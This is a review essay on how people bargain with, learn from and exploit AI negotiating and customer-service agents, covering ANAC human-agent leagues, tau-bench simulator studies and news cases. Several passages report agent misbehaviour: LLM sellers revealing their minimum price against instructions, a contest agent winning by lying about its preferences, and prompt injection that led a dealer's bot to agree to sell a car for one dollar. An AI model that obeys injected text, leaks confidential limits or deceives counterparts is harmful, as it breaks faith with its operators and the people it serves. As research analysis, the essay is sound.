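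The sellers did worse. Those based on three of the four models often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions. With two of the models, the median deal was $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole $10,000 of bargaining room. Shah and colleagues interpret the buyers' low offers as a failure to work out the other side's position, but a buyer who pays the seller's minimum could hardly have done better. The sellers' disclosures are the more serious weakness, because if sellers do the same with human buyers, a person could learn the minimum price just by asking. Shah and colleagues also conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but four small models are weak evidence for that, and no human in the experiment bargained with a model.

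*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows why similar scores in separate groups can mislead. Groups of three people, or of three copies of a model, traded coloured chips that each player valued differently. In the medium-difficulty version, people achieved 59% of the best possible gains and models achieved 62%. But the models proposed generous trades that other models usually accepted, while people proposed trades that looked fairer and were refused more often. A generous proposer might do badly among people who accepted its trades and offered less in return. Qian and colleagues did not mix people with models, so the experiment doesn't show whether that would happen.

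People may also treat a partner differently once they think it is an AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people split 12 points in groups of three, where any two could make a deal without the third. The screen labelled some players "AI", although all of them were human. In groups where only some players had this label, those players earned about 18% less. They were left out of slightly more deals, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined. The gap showed little sign of changing over the ten rounds each group played together. Lewis and colleagues' agent avoided this penalty because it posed as a person, which an agent that has to identify itself as AI could not do.

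### Ten rounds against the same model

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) comes closer to measuring adaptation, because the same people repeatedly played against the same unchanged agent. Each of the 78 people recruited at the University of Osaka played ten rounds. One group of 26 played against each other, and two groups of 26 played against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which kept no memory between rounds.

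In each round, the players had 100 points to divide. Player 1 made an offer. If player 2 refused it, player 2 made a counteroffer, and if player 1 refused that, player 1 made a final offer. Each new stage multiplied the value of player 1's points by 0.6 and player 2's by 0.4. Working backwards gives the standard prediction for players who care only about money. At the last stage, player 1 could keep almost everything, worth 36 after two discounts. Player 2 would therefore have to offer 60 points at the second stage (60 × 0.6 = 36), keeping 40, worth 16 after one discount. So player 1 should open by offering 16, and player 2 should accept.

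Hardly anyone did this. People offered other people 41.7 points on average and offered GPT-5.4 38.2. When GPT-5.4 moved first, it offered exactly 40 in 253 of 260 rounds. This habit is easy to spot, but a player 2 who knows about it can't gain by refusing, because the most they could then win is all 100 points at the second stage, which are worth 40.

GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable when it moved second. In the basic version, it refused 20 of the 130 offers that people made, and its counteroffers gave the person 58 points on average, worth about 35 after the discount. Every counteroffer left the model with less than it had just turned down. People therefore risked fairly little by making low offers. For example, if an offer of 40 were certain to be accepted, an offer of 30 would still do better on average as long as the model accepted it more than about 71% of the time.

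People offered less as the rounds went on, but the drop was about as large when they played each other, which suggests that they were learning about the game more than about the model. As player 2, their willingness to accept offers below 50 rose more against GPT-5.4 than against people and came close to 100% in the later rounds, so the model's opening offers became more successful with repetition. Fu and colleagues found no significant change in participants' earnings over the ten rounds.

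People played all the rounds in one session of about an hour and could not share what they learned with each other. The researchers also had not trained GPT-5.4 for this game, only given it instructions. An agent trained to get as much as possible from its counterpart might leave people more room to learn a better response, as the seller with the falling price does.

The second group that faced GPT-5.4 knew that their pay might depend on what an AI agent had earned in another pairing. This setup was meant to mimic bots that bargain for a human or a company. These participants accepted 97.6% of the model's offers below 50, compared with 86.0% in the basic version. Fu and colleagues also summarise *Haggling with a bot* (Chen and Huang, 2026), in which people playing retailers bargained with language models playing suppliers. Most results resembled those of bargaining between people. The models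 got higher wholesale prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could only exchange structured offers. Vaccaro and Curhan describe the evidence on whether people bargain differently with AI as mixed.

### Freight brokers and suppliers

Repeat encounters are routine in business. Freight brokers, who find trucking companies to carry other firms' goods, haggle with carriers over thousands of loads a day. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, propose a broker agent in which a formula sets every price and a language model, if there is one, only puts the offers into words. The formula starts near the lowest rate, $r_{\min}$, and rises to a target:

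$$\text{offer}(t) = r_{\min} + t^{1/\beta}\,(r_{\text{target}} - r_{\min}), \qquad \beta = \frac{3}{100\,s}$$

Here $t$ is the share of rounds that have passed, and $s$ is the difference between the target and the lowest rate, divided by the lowest rate. The broker concedes early when there is little room to bargain, because $\beta$ is large, and holds out when there is a lot. Suppose the lowest rate is $2,000, the target is $2,150 and the talks last ten rounds. Then $\beta$ is 0.4, and the broker offers about $2,027 in round 5, $2,086 in round 8 and $2,150 in round 10.

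A carrier can't talk this agent into a higher price, because the language model has no influence on the price. But a carrier that knew the schedule would gain $123 by waiting from round 5 to round 10. If it knew the formula and the number of rounds, it could also estimate the final offer from a few early ones. The agent never lowers its offer, even if the broker's pricing system lowers the target partway through the negotiation. Nguyen and colleagues designed it this way because carriers see a withdrawn offer as a sign of bad faith. This rule also removes one risk of waiting, so a carrier that waits mainly risks losing the load to another carrier.

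The researchers ran 115,125 negotiations over invented loads. Some carriers were language models, and the others were five scripted types, such as one that barely moves from its opening price. Against the scripted carriers, the formula saved the broker about as much as a language model that set its own prices, and reached agreement about as often. All the carriers were simulated, so the evaluation doesn't test how human carriers would differ from the simulated ones, or what carriers would learn over a year of dealing with the same broker.

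Large companies already use bots to negotiate with real suppliers. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart's system negotiates replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval, but does not describe how Walmart trained or tested it. At Maersk, the shipping company, a person approves the final agreement, and the AI got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier. Revilla and Saenz attribute this to the AI growing smarter. If so, the Maersk agent did not stay fixed, and the learning they describe is on the company's side. But prices could also have improved because suppliers came to trust the process or because those who disliked the terms dropped out, and the article gives no figures to distinguish these explanations.

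Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Revilla and Saenz measured whether carriers or suppliers learn a bot's pattern. Suppliers have good reason to try, since they are professionals who can record every offer and share the records with colleagues. How much practice they get will vary. The vendor Gain told Modern Retail (2026) that its bots can handle suppliers a retailer may not have worked with recently, and those suppliers may meet a bot only occasionally.

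*Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people playing suppliers gave bigger discounts to a competitive chatbot but trusted a collaborative one more and were keener to deal with it again. A bot that bargains hard may therefore lose the suppliers it squeezed most, which would bias a company's search of its own records for signs that suppliers are learning.

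## The human-agent negotiation competitions, 2017 to 2026

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) is a yearly contest in which research groups enter programs that bargain. It has run since 2010, lately alongside IJCAI, a large AI conference (ANAC, 2026). In most of its leagues the programs bargain with each other, but in 2017 the organisers added a league in which programs bargain with people. In the 2018 edition, each person met the same agent three times, and in a 2025 pilot some people came back more than a hundred times.

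Until 2022 this league used a website called IAGO, where people propose splits, choose from ready-made sentences, state their preferences and send emojis. Designers received the list of sentences and the source code of a simple agent, Pinocchio, which served as the baseline. The organisers kept the exact task secret, so nobody could train an agent on it.

### 2017: one negotiation per person

*Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2018) describes a single 10-minute negotiation over four kinds of item. Both sides wanted the same kind most but ranked others differently, so a good deal could leave both better off than an even split of everything. Each side also had a reservation value. The organisers recruited 25 people per agent on Mechanical Turk, and each person negotiated with only one agent. People earned lottery tickets for $10 prizes with their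 points.

LyingAgent had the highest average score, 9.64 points above Pinocchio's. Cena, which opened by demanding 90% of the total value and used tough, angry messages, came second, 6.86 points above Pinocchio's. The difference between LyingAgent and Cena was not statistically significant.

LyingAgent relied on the *fixed-pie lie*, negotiation researchers' term for pretending to want the same things as the other side. Suppose there are three apples and three pears. The person values apples at 3 points each and pears at 1, and the agent's real values are the reverse. If each took the fruit they preferred, both would get 9 points. Instead, the agent claims to share the person's values, offers two apples, and takes the remaining apple and all three pears. By the stated values, each side gets 6 points, but the agent really gets 10. In the real contest, people thought the deal was fair when the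 split was much closer to 70/30.

LyingAgent's lie depended on people telling it what they really wanted. When it made many offers, it did better with people who had told it their preferences and much worse with people who had not. IAGO recorded whether people's statements were true, and Mell and colleagues report that people rarely lied. But each person negotiated with the agent only once. Someone who met it again could stop telling it what they wanted, or hold out for all three apples, which would bring both sides back to 9.

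The organisers had warned that the tactics of Cena and LyingAgent might backfire in repeated negotiations, with scores "plummeting in later rounds".

### 2018: three negotiations with the same agent

The next edition replaced the single negotiation with three seven-minute ones, worth the same total but with the items rearranged. *The Likeability-Success Tradeoff* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2019) tested ten submitted agents and Pinocchio, each with about 25 people. Only the agent's total points counted for prizes, on the theory that an agent people disliked would lose points later.

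The agents' average score rose from 24.8 points in the first round to 26.7 in the second, then fell to 25.9 in the third. The rise came partly from the winner, Equalist, whose score jumped from 24.5 to 36.1. If the eleven agents count equally, the other ten averaged about 24.8, 25.8 and 25.6 points in the three rounds.

Equalist, designed at Bar-Ilan University, totalled 89.72 points, against 72.82 for Pinocchio. It traded favours across rounds, offering the person a very good deal in the first negotiation in exchange for a very good deal for itself in the second. It bargained hard in the third. Subtracting its scores in the first two rounds from its total gives about 29 points for the third.

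The favour seems to have barely lowered Equalist's first-round score, which was only 0.3 points below the average agent's. In the second round, Equalist scored 9.4 points more than average. Mell and colleagues suggest that people understand returning a favour but have trouble keeping track of how much they owe. People did not seem to like Equalist less for this, although in general they liked an agent less the further ahead of them it finished.

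A person who knew the plan could accept the first deal and then refuse to return the favour. But nobody in the experiment could have learned the plan from experience, because it took all three rounds to play out and each person saw it only once. Students playing rock-paper-scissors needed 200 rounds or more to make progress against bots with only moderately complicated rules.

People may have found a weakness in one agent, Emma, whose average score fell from 25.4 to 20.5 between the first two rounds. During the first half of a negotiation, Emma based its counteroffers on how many items each side got, regardless of their value. A person who noticed could have given it several low-value items in return for a valuable one. However, Mell and colleagues did not test why the score fell, and Emma's rule may simply have worked less well with the second arrangement of items.

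Pinocchio would give the cleanest measure of adaptation, because its behaviour did not change over time or depend on earlier rounds. Any fall in its score would have to come from the people or the rearranged items. The paper shows Pinocchio's three rounds only as bars in a chart and reports no test of a trend. Pinocchio's total works out at 24.3 points per round. Several other agents used earlier rounds to learn about the person. Morty, for example, stalled during the first negotiation to gather information, then adjusted how fast it conceded. A steady score for these agents could hide people's learning, because the agents were learning too.

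Over three meetings, the agents exploited people more than people exploited the agents. This is stronger evidence than a single session would give, because people had two chances to respond to what they had seen. But they bargained for at most 21 minutes, for small prizes, and had no way to share what they learned with each other. They also had to face the same agent in every round, whereas customers can go elsewhere.

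### Does experience make people more willing to deceive?

Few people lied to the agents in 2017, but that could change with practice. A companion paper, *Welcome to the Real World: How Agent Strategy Increases Human Willingness to Deceive* (Mell, Lucas and Gratch, 2018), found that an agent's strategy could make people more willing to deceive. Mell, Lucas and colleagues followed it with three studies in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2020). They built a questionnaire on manipulative tactics and found that people's earlier negotiating experience affected which tactics they endorsed. In the third study, taking part in a negotiation was enough to change people's answers.

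This is different from discovering a pattern. A person treated harshly by one agent may be more willing to mislead the next, without having learned anything about how the second agent works. Under the formula that separates mismatch from adaptation, the second agent's operator would count this willingness as mismatch, because it would already be present when the person first met that agent.

The studies concern one-off negotiations, and people who endorse a tactic may not use it. They make it plausible that honest first-time customers become less honest, but the size of the effect on an agent's score is unknown. It could be large for LyingAgent, since its method depended on people telling the truth.

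### 2025: people who came back a hundred times

At IJCAI in Montreal in August 2025, the organisers ran a pilot in which the human players competed for the prizes. According to ANAC's *HAN 2025 Pilot* (2025), 27 participants completed 1,452 negotiations over three days, and the winners shared $1,000. A person and an AI agent took turns, and each could accept the other's offer, make a counteroffer or walk away. If they hadn't reached a deal after five minutes or 100 offers, both got their reservation values. According to ANAC's briefing for players (2025), the interface showed people what each offer was worth to them and could generate offers in a chosen range of scores.

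There were three types of scenario, and the results for each were as follows.

| Scenario | Negotiations | Average score | Highest score | Ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 446 | 36.5 | 100 | 49% |
| Island | 477 | 30.9 | 93.9 | 47% |
| Grocery | 529 | 29.8 | 97.9 | 40% |

The two winners, Hossein Savari and Shota Takayama, scored 95.6 and 95.4 after 177 and 203 negotiations, while averages were 30 to 36. The scoring rule kept only a player's best three results in each scenario, so comparing the winners' scores with everyone's average results does not by itself show that the two had learned how to beat the agent.

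A calculation shows how much the rule can do. If a player's scores are random and spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average of the best three out of $n$ is

$$100 \times \frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

With 60 negotiations per scenario, roughly what the winners played, that comes to 96.7, so a player who learned nothing would have beaten both winners.

Real scores were not spread evenly, since more than half of the negotiations ended without a deal. In a more realistic model, each negotiation has a 45% chance of ending in a deal worth anything from 45 to 100, and otherwise scores 0. The average score is then about 33, close to the real average. The table compares this model's predictions with the scores of the top five players and every fourth player after that, assuming that each player's negotiations were spread evenly over the scenarios.

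| Place | Negotiations | Actual score | Predicted by chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 | 95.6 | 96 |
| 2 | 203 | 95.4 | 96 |
| 3 | 154 | 86.3 | 95 |
| 4 | 171 | 84.5 | 96 |
| 5 | 119 | 82.6 | 94 |
| 9 | 76 | 76.8 | 91 |
| 13 | 49 | 70.5 | 86 |
| 17 | 20 | 43.8 | 63 |

So persistence alone could have produced scores like the winners', and much of the ranking follows the number of attempts. But the model overestimates everyone else's scores, which suggests that very high scores were harder to get than in the model. The players in third and fourth place made 154 and 171 attempts and ended about ten points below the winners, so the winners probably did something that those two did not.

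They may not have learned this during the contest. Savari also led the team whose agent tied for first place in ANAC's *ANL 2025* (2025), the league in which programs negotiate with each other, so he entered as an expert. A software fault may also have helped. Some people who played more than 100 negotiations saw the same scenarios again until the organisers fixed it on the second evening. Only five players passed 100, and they took the top five places.

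The winners' typical results must have been far below 95. Together they played 380 of the 1,452 negotiations, so if they had averaged 95, the other 25 players would have had to average about 10 for the overall average to be 32. That is hard to reconcile with the 70s and 80s that many of those players reached in their best three.

The rule also gave players reason to demand nearly everything and walk away if the agent refused, since a failed negotiation did them no harm once they had three good results. This may explain why so few negotiations ended in a deal. In Facebook's 2017 experiment, where every conversation counted, even the most stubborn agent reached a deal with people 57% of the time.

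Customers are sometimes in the same position. Suppose a complaints agent wrongly grants a refund in 5% of conversations, and customers can start as many conversations as they like. A person who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting a refund at least once ($1 - 0.95^{20}$). They only need to know that the agent doesn't remember them between conversations. The refunds would now go to people who kept trying, but the agent's average score per conversation would stay the same, so an operator who watched only that average would miss the problem.

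The organisers would need each person's scores from every negotiation, in the order played, to find out whether the players learned. The website had a tab showing individual results, so the records probably exist. If the agents stayed fixed and the later scenarios were new but equally hard, a rise in a player's average would show learning. A final batch of negotiations against an unfamiliar agent would show how much of that learning was about the game or the interface. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on two other leagues, in which programs face programs.

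For 2026, the organisers proposed a similar rule for people. The March version of ANAC's *Call for Submissions* (2026), which Baarslag (2026) circulated in *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition at IJCAI 2026*, offered prizes to the best human negotiators and counted only their best sessions. It gave human learning as the reason, so that nobody would lose points for practising. The rule is fair to beginners, but it discards the early scores that would show how much they improved.

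### 2026: simulated people first, then real ones

The 2026 league returned to judging the agents. As with many commercial systems, the agents would face simulated people first and real people afterwards. A later version of ANAC's *Call for Submissions* (2026) describes a first round against "personality-adjusted verified LLM negotiators simulating human negotiators". The organisers would then test selected agents on people recruited online, who would decide the finalists and the winners. The call does not explain how the organisers verified the simulated negotiators.

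In 2026, agents could send people any text, as in 2017 and 2018, but people could now answer in their own words instead of choosing ready-made sentences. ANAC's *HAN 2026 Template Documentation* (2026) required every entrant who used a language model to use the same small one, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. Entrants could change its instructions or attach it to a conventional bargaining program. One of the supplied example agents concedes on a timetable, holding out for most of the negotiation, and uses the language model only to write its messages. A person who had met it before would know to wait for it to concede, as buyers do when they expect a seller's price to fall.

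Before the deadline, designers could upload new versions as often as they liked and see how each one did in regular online tournaments. A designer who keeps the higher-scoring version is doing by hand what reinforcement learning does automatically, and may fit the agent to the quirks of its test partners in the same way. ANAC does not name these partners, but they seem to have been a fixed set. In nine tournaments with 20 to 24 entrants, each entrant played exactly 24 negotiations regardless of the number of entrants, as would happen if every agent were tested against the same simulated people.

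The scores in ANAC's *Tournament 19180 Results* are very noisy, and agents often ended at 0 or 10,000, which seem to be the ends of the scale. Of the 22 entrants listed besides the organisers' default agent, 20 scored 10,000 in at least a quarter of their negotiations, and 14 scored 0 in at least a quarter. If the scale measures how much of the available gain the agent won, its partners often gave in completely or didn't deal at all. People usually bargain in a less all-or-nothing way, so they might be quite different partners for the agents.

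The 22 entrants averaged between 3,521 and 5,948. Each average comes from 24 negotiations, whose results had a standard deviation of about 4,400. If the negotiations were independent, chance alone would give the averages a standard deviation of about $4400/\sqrt{24} \approx 900$. The actual figure was about 690, so the 22 could have been equally good. NeoNegotiator came 21st of 23 in one tournament and second of 24 in a later one, under the same version number.

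NegotiatorX averaged about 5,250 points across nine tournaments and AdaptiveBargainNegotiator about 3,190 across eight, a difference far too large to be luck. The default agent usually came last. Roughly 200 negotiations per agent were therefore enough for the partners to distinguish strong entries from weak ones, but telling apart two agents whose true averages differ by 500 points would take about 600 per agent.

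The league ended on 20 August 2026. ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) reports that the organisers announced winners in two categories, one for the agent's own gain and one for how people judged it. The final standings are separate from the frozen leaderboard of the online tournaments, which Closerv22 led with 5,948 points. That leaderboard reflects one noisy tournament, so it is a poor guide to how the agents ranked even with simulated partners, and a different order among people would not show that the simulation was wrong. NegotiatorX, which had won three of the nine tournaments, was not among the 19 agents listed for the official competition because its entry broke a naming rule.

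To find out whether simulated people picked the right agents, the organisers would only need to send a few low-scoring agents from the first round on to the human round, then compare each agent's pooled simulated results with its results against people. If only the best agents advance, the finalists will be so alike that even an accurate simulator would predict their order badly.

Neither round measures adaptation unless the same people return, but the competition now offers a way to study it. ANAC's rules require it to publish every agent's code after the winners are announced, and its practice website stays open, so anyone can bargain with last season's agents as often as they like. Instead of waiting for players to find an agent's habits themselves, a researcher could give one group the agent's code, or a plain description of its habits, and let another group play without it. The difference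 between the groups would show how much worse the agent does against people who know its policy, which comes close to measuring its exploitability.

### The MIT contest: people who rewrite the negotiator

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a contest, run by researchers at MIT, in which people took part only through agents. Participants wrote instructions for a negotiating agent in ordinary language and then revised them. The researchers ran over 180,000 negotiations between the resulting agents. Warm agents tended to do better on the main measures, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share.

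Here people learned from the negotiations, and their agents applied the lessons. Someone who bargains directly has to notice an opponent's habit, remember it and act on it under time pressure, while someone who writes an agent's instructions can read a transcript at leisure and add a line that the agent applies in every later negotiation. If companies and customers both send agents, one customer's discovery could spread as a sentence that others paste into their own agents' instructions.

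Participants could keep changing their agents, so the opponents each agent faced could change too. An instruction that worked well in one round might fail once rivals had revised theirs. The contest is therefore weak evidence of how fast people would learn to beat one unchanging agent, and a high score reflects performance against those particular competitors.

Some participants used *prompt injection*, which means putting text in a message so that the other side's language model treats it as an instruction. People could not do this to Pinocchio and Equalist, because they could send them only offers, emojis and ready-made sentences. ANAC has allowed its human players to write free text since 2025, so in principle they could try prompt injection on an agent that runs on a language model. Finding a pattern in how an agent concedes can take many negotiations, and exploiting it takes some skill,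 but somebody who has never bargained with the agent can copy a message that works as an instruction.

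## Customer service agents with simulated, recruited and real customers

A customer service agent can cancel an order, rebook a flight or issue a refund, subject to a written policy. Customers can gain by learning how to persuade it to break that policy. Researchers mostly test these agents on simulated customers, but in 2026 two groups had people play the customers instead. Journalists have also reported on how the public uses companies' support bots.

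### How τ-bench scores an agent

Both groups used a test from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). The agent works for an invented online shop or airline. It has a policy document and tools, which are small programs that read or change the company's database. GPT-4 plays the customer from a script that the agent can't see. There are 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one shop task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and swap a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the agent can do only the return or only the swap, the customer wants whichever saves more money, and wants to know how much each would save.

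Yao and colleagues rewrote each script until only one final state of the database could be right. The score multiplies two checks:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first is 1 if the database ends up exactly as it should, and 0 otherwise. In the example, the agent must record the return of the water bottle and nothing else. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the facts the customer asked for, which in the example are the amounts 54.04 and 41.64.

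The score is quick to compute and hard to dispute, but it covers little of what the agent tells the customer. An agent that also promised a free chair without recording the promise would still score 1. Zhao and colleagues trained their agent without the second check, so nothing the agent wrote affected its reward unless it changed the database.

Yao and colleagues also measured consistency using pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ separate attempts at the same task. In 2024, an agent running on GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been $0.61^8$, or 2%, so the agent must have been reliable at some tasks and poor at others. When the policy forbids the refund a customer wants, the agent succeeds by refusing, so one minus pass^8 is the chance that someone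 who asks eight times gets the refund at least once. However, the simulated customer starts afresh on each attempt, whereas a real person remembers the earlier ones.

Later tests still simulate the customer. Zhao and colleagues also used τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that adds a phone company whose customers have their own tools. *T1-Bench* (2026) covers several kinds of service business and runs without any people.

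### 451 people play the customer

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had 451 people play the customer in all 165 tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task once, for a total of 495 conversations with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers.

They scored each model's resemblance to people on an index from 0 to 100, which averages six parts. Four parts describe how the customer talks: its style, how much information it gives at once, how it asks for clarification and how it reacts when things go wrong. For each habit, the researchers compared its rate in the model's messages ($M$) with its rate in people's ($H$):

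$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, for a similarity of about 48. The fifth part compares the agent's success rate with the model and with people on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth compares the ratings each gave the agent afterwards. One group of people scored 92.7 when compared with another group. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and more capable models were not reliably better at imitating people.

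The agent did better with simulated customers, completing up to 77.8% of tasks with them and 63.6% with people. People gave the agent less information, and it often had to ask them for details. About 29% of their messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of the messages GPT-4o wrote as a simulated customer. One person took eight turns to return an air purifier, while GPT-4o finished the same task in three. When the agent opened the wrong flight booking, a person wrote "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else for the agent to do.

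Four models trained specifically to imitate people brought the agent's score below 63.6%. The researchers attributed this to the models' trouble following the scripts, not to greater realism.

Simulated customers also gave more favorable feedback than people did. On a three-point scale of how human the agent seemed, GPT-5.1's ratings were 1.11 points higher. It gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ones for whether the agent had done the task.

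People also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic database check. They counted 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check as successes, and 33% of those that passed as failures or only partial successes. Some may have got what they wanted in a way the check doesn't accept. A customer who talks an agent into a forbidden refund will probably rate the conversation highly, so training on customers' ratings would teach the agent to give such refunds, even though the check would mark the conversation as a failure.

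The index is a poor guide to which simulator best predicts an agent's score, because four of its six parts concern the way customers talk. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 on style, but the agent's success rates with it differed from those with people by only 9.6 points on average across difficulty levels. The average difference was 11.9 points for DeepSeek-V3.1, which topped the index, and 8.1 points between separate groups of people. The way customers talk matters more in training, because an agent that always receives complete information gets no practice at asking for it.

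### Customers from four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether one simulator can stand in for all kinds of customers. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and first changed only the model that played the customer in the 115 shop tasks. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two companies using different simulators could therefore report results nearly nine points apart for the same agent, which is about as much as reinforcement learning added to the score of Zhao and colleagues' largest agent.

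The researchers then picked 18 shop tasks for people to try. To grade difficulty, they ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and picked three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. They recruited about 40 people for each of nine groups, except one for which they found only 22. Six groups were American, split by age and dialect, and the others were young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person did four tasks.

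The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with Americans, against 50% with the simulator. The simulator underestimated success on the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded in simulated runs but succeeded with 30.8% of people. It overestimated success on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, where the rate with people was 39.0%. Outside the United States, it also consistently overestimated success on the easiest tasks.

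The result for the hardest tasks is partly a statistical artefact. A task that the agent can do 20% of the time will fail in all five runs about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), so some tasks landed in the bottom group through bad luck. If true success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, tasks with no successes in five runs would really succeed about 14% of the time, and tasks with three successes about 57%. On that assumption, the simulator's underestimate of success on the hardest tasks shrinks from 31 points to about 17, while its overestimate on the moderate ones barely changes, from 21 points to about 18. Each level also contained only three tasks, so one unusual task could shift a result considerably.

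The agent also did better with some groups of Americans than with others. Seshadri and colleagues compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. The table shows how often the agent succeeded with each group.

| Age | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English |
|---|---|---|
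| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% |

The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The agent more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, when serving speakers of African American Vernacular English. Because all speakers of one dialect were White and all speakers of the other were Black, the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. The differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

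An agent's average success rate could also mislead a company by rising when poorly served customers leave. Suppose the two dialect groups are equally large among its customers, and half the speakers of African American Vernacular English stop using the agent because it so often fails them. At these success rates, the average would rise from 45.0% to 46.9%, although the agent had not improved for anybody.

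### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies found simulated customers too polite. The Carnegie Mellon researchers concluded that most simulators make an agent look better than it is, while Seshadri and colleagues found errors in both directions. For speakers of Standard American English, their simulator's overall average was almost exactly right. The choice of simulator may explain much of the difference between the studies. Seshadri and colleagues simulated customers with GPT-4o, which was among the simulators closest to people in the Carnegie Mellon study when judged by the agent's success rates. They also used an older agent and no airline tasks.

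The Carnegie Mellon researchers describe simulated customers as too wordy, but Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers wrote 13.4 words per message, within the 11.2 to 14.8 that the groups of people averaged. Seshadri and colleagues had removed personality traits from the scripts and given everyone the same kind of opening line, which probably made the simulated customers and the people more alike.

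It is also unclear whether better instructions can fix a simulator. The Carnegie Mellon researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed too much uncertainty and showed less emotion. Its score on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues asked GPT-4o only to use polite phrases sparingly. This brought its results closer to those of Indian and Kenyan participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English, but further from those of Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English.

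Seshadri and colleagues also note that 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level after this change. Chance could account for many of these moves. If the agent completes a task half the time, repeating the five runs with no change has a 75% chance of putting the task on a different level.

### Why recruited customers can't show adaptation

The participants in both studies had different motives from real customers. The researchers gave them a script and asked them to complete the task, and they could not keep any refund they obtained. Seshadri and colleagues paid everyone the same standard rate and told them not to invent anything beyond the script.

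The Carnegie Mellon researchers also had GPT-5 check whether each person played the part properly, including whether they made up facts, and kept only the conversations that passed. This is sensible for a study of ordinary customers, but it would tend to remove anyone who invented a broken parcel to see what the agent would do.

Both studies therefore measure mismatch. In the Carnegie Mellon study, 451 people had 495 conversations, so nearly everyone talked to the agent only once. In the other study, participants talked to the same agent four times in about 40 minutes, with the tasks in random order, but Seshadri and colleagues accounted for the repeats only to get their statistics right. Comparing people's first conversations with their fourth would be a small test of adaptation. The agent's score might well rise, because these customers wanted it to succeed and would learn to give it what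 it needed, as the users of the image generator did. Simulated customers built to be difficult, a remedy discussed later, act in bad faith as these participants did not, but they don't show how quickly real people learn.

### Customers who talked a bot into a discount

Evidence about real customers comes mostly from news reports, and its quality varies. Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* retells a post that a British shop owner put on Reddit in February 2026. He wrote that a customer had talked his shop's chatbot into a 25% discount, bargained it up to 80% and placed an order worth more than £8,000. When he wrote to cancel, the customer gave him three days to honour the order or face the small claims court. The article relies on this one anonymous post, and there is no sign that anyone checked it. It doesn't name the chatbot or describe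 how its maker had tested it.

If the story is true, the customer needed no earlier experience with the bot. They learned from a 25% discount that it would lower the price, and found out how far by asking for more. This happened within one purchase, so it counts as mismatch. Adaptation would begin with the next customer who had read the post and opened by asking for 80% off.

An older case involved less bargaining. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* describes how, in late 2023, a visitor to a Californian Chevrolet dealer's website told its ChatGPT-based sales bot to agree with everything he said. The bot then agreed to sell him a $76,000 car for one dollar. Some entrants in the MIT negotiation contest used the same tactic, prompt injection, against rival agents. The case is now mainly of historical interest because today's models are very different.

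An Air Canada case from early 2024 often appears beside these two, but the customer did not manipulate the chatbot. It told him about a refund procedure that did not exist, and he bought full-price tickets expecting to get some of the money back. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told him. He had no reason to doubt the chatbot, whereas the British customer had pressed for the discount. The ruling leaves open whether the shop owner could simply cancel, as several commenters told him.

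### Support bots as free assistants

Other people use a company's support bot for free access to the language model behind it. AI firms charge by the *token*, a word or piece of a word, so when someone gets a shop's bot to write computer code, the shop pays for it. CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) warns companies that such use raises their costs and makes it harder to tell whether a bot is paying for itself.

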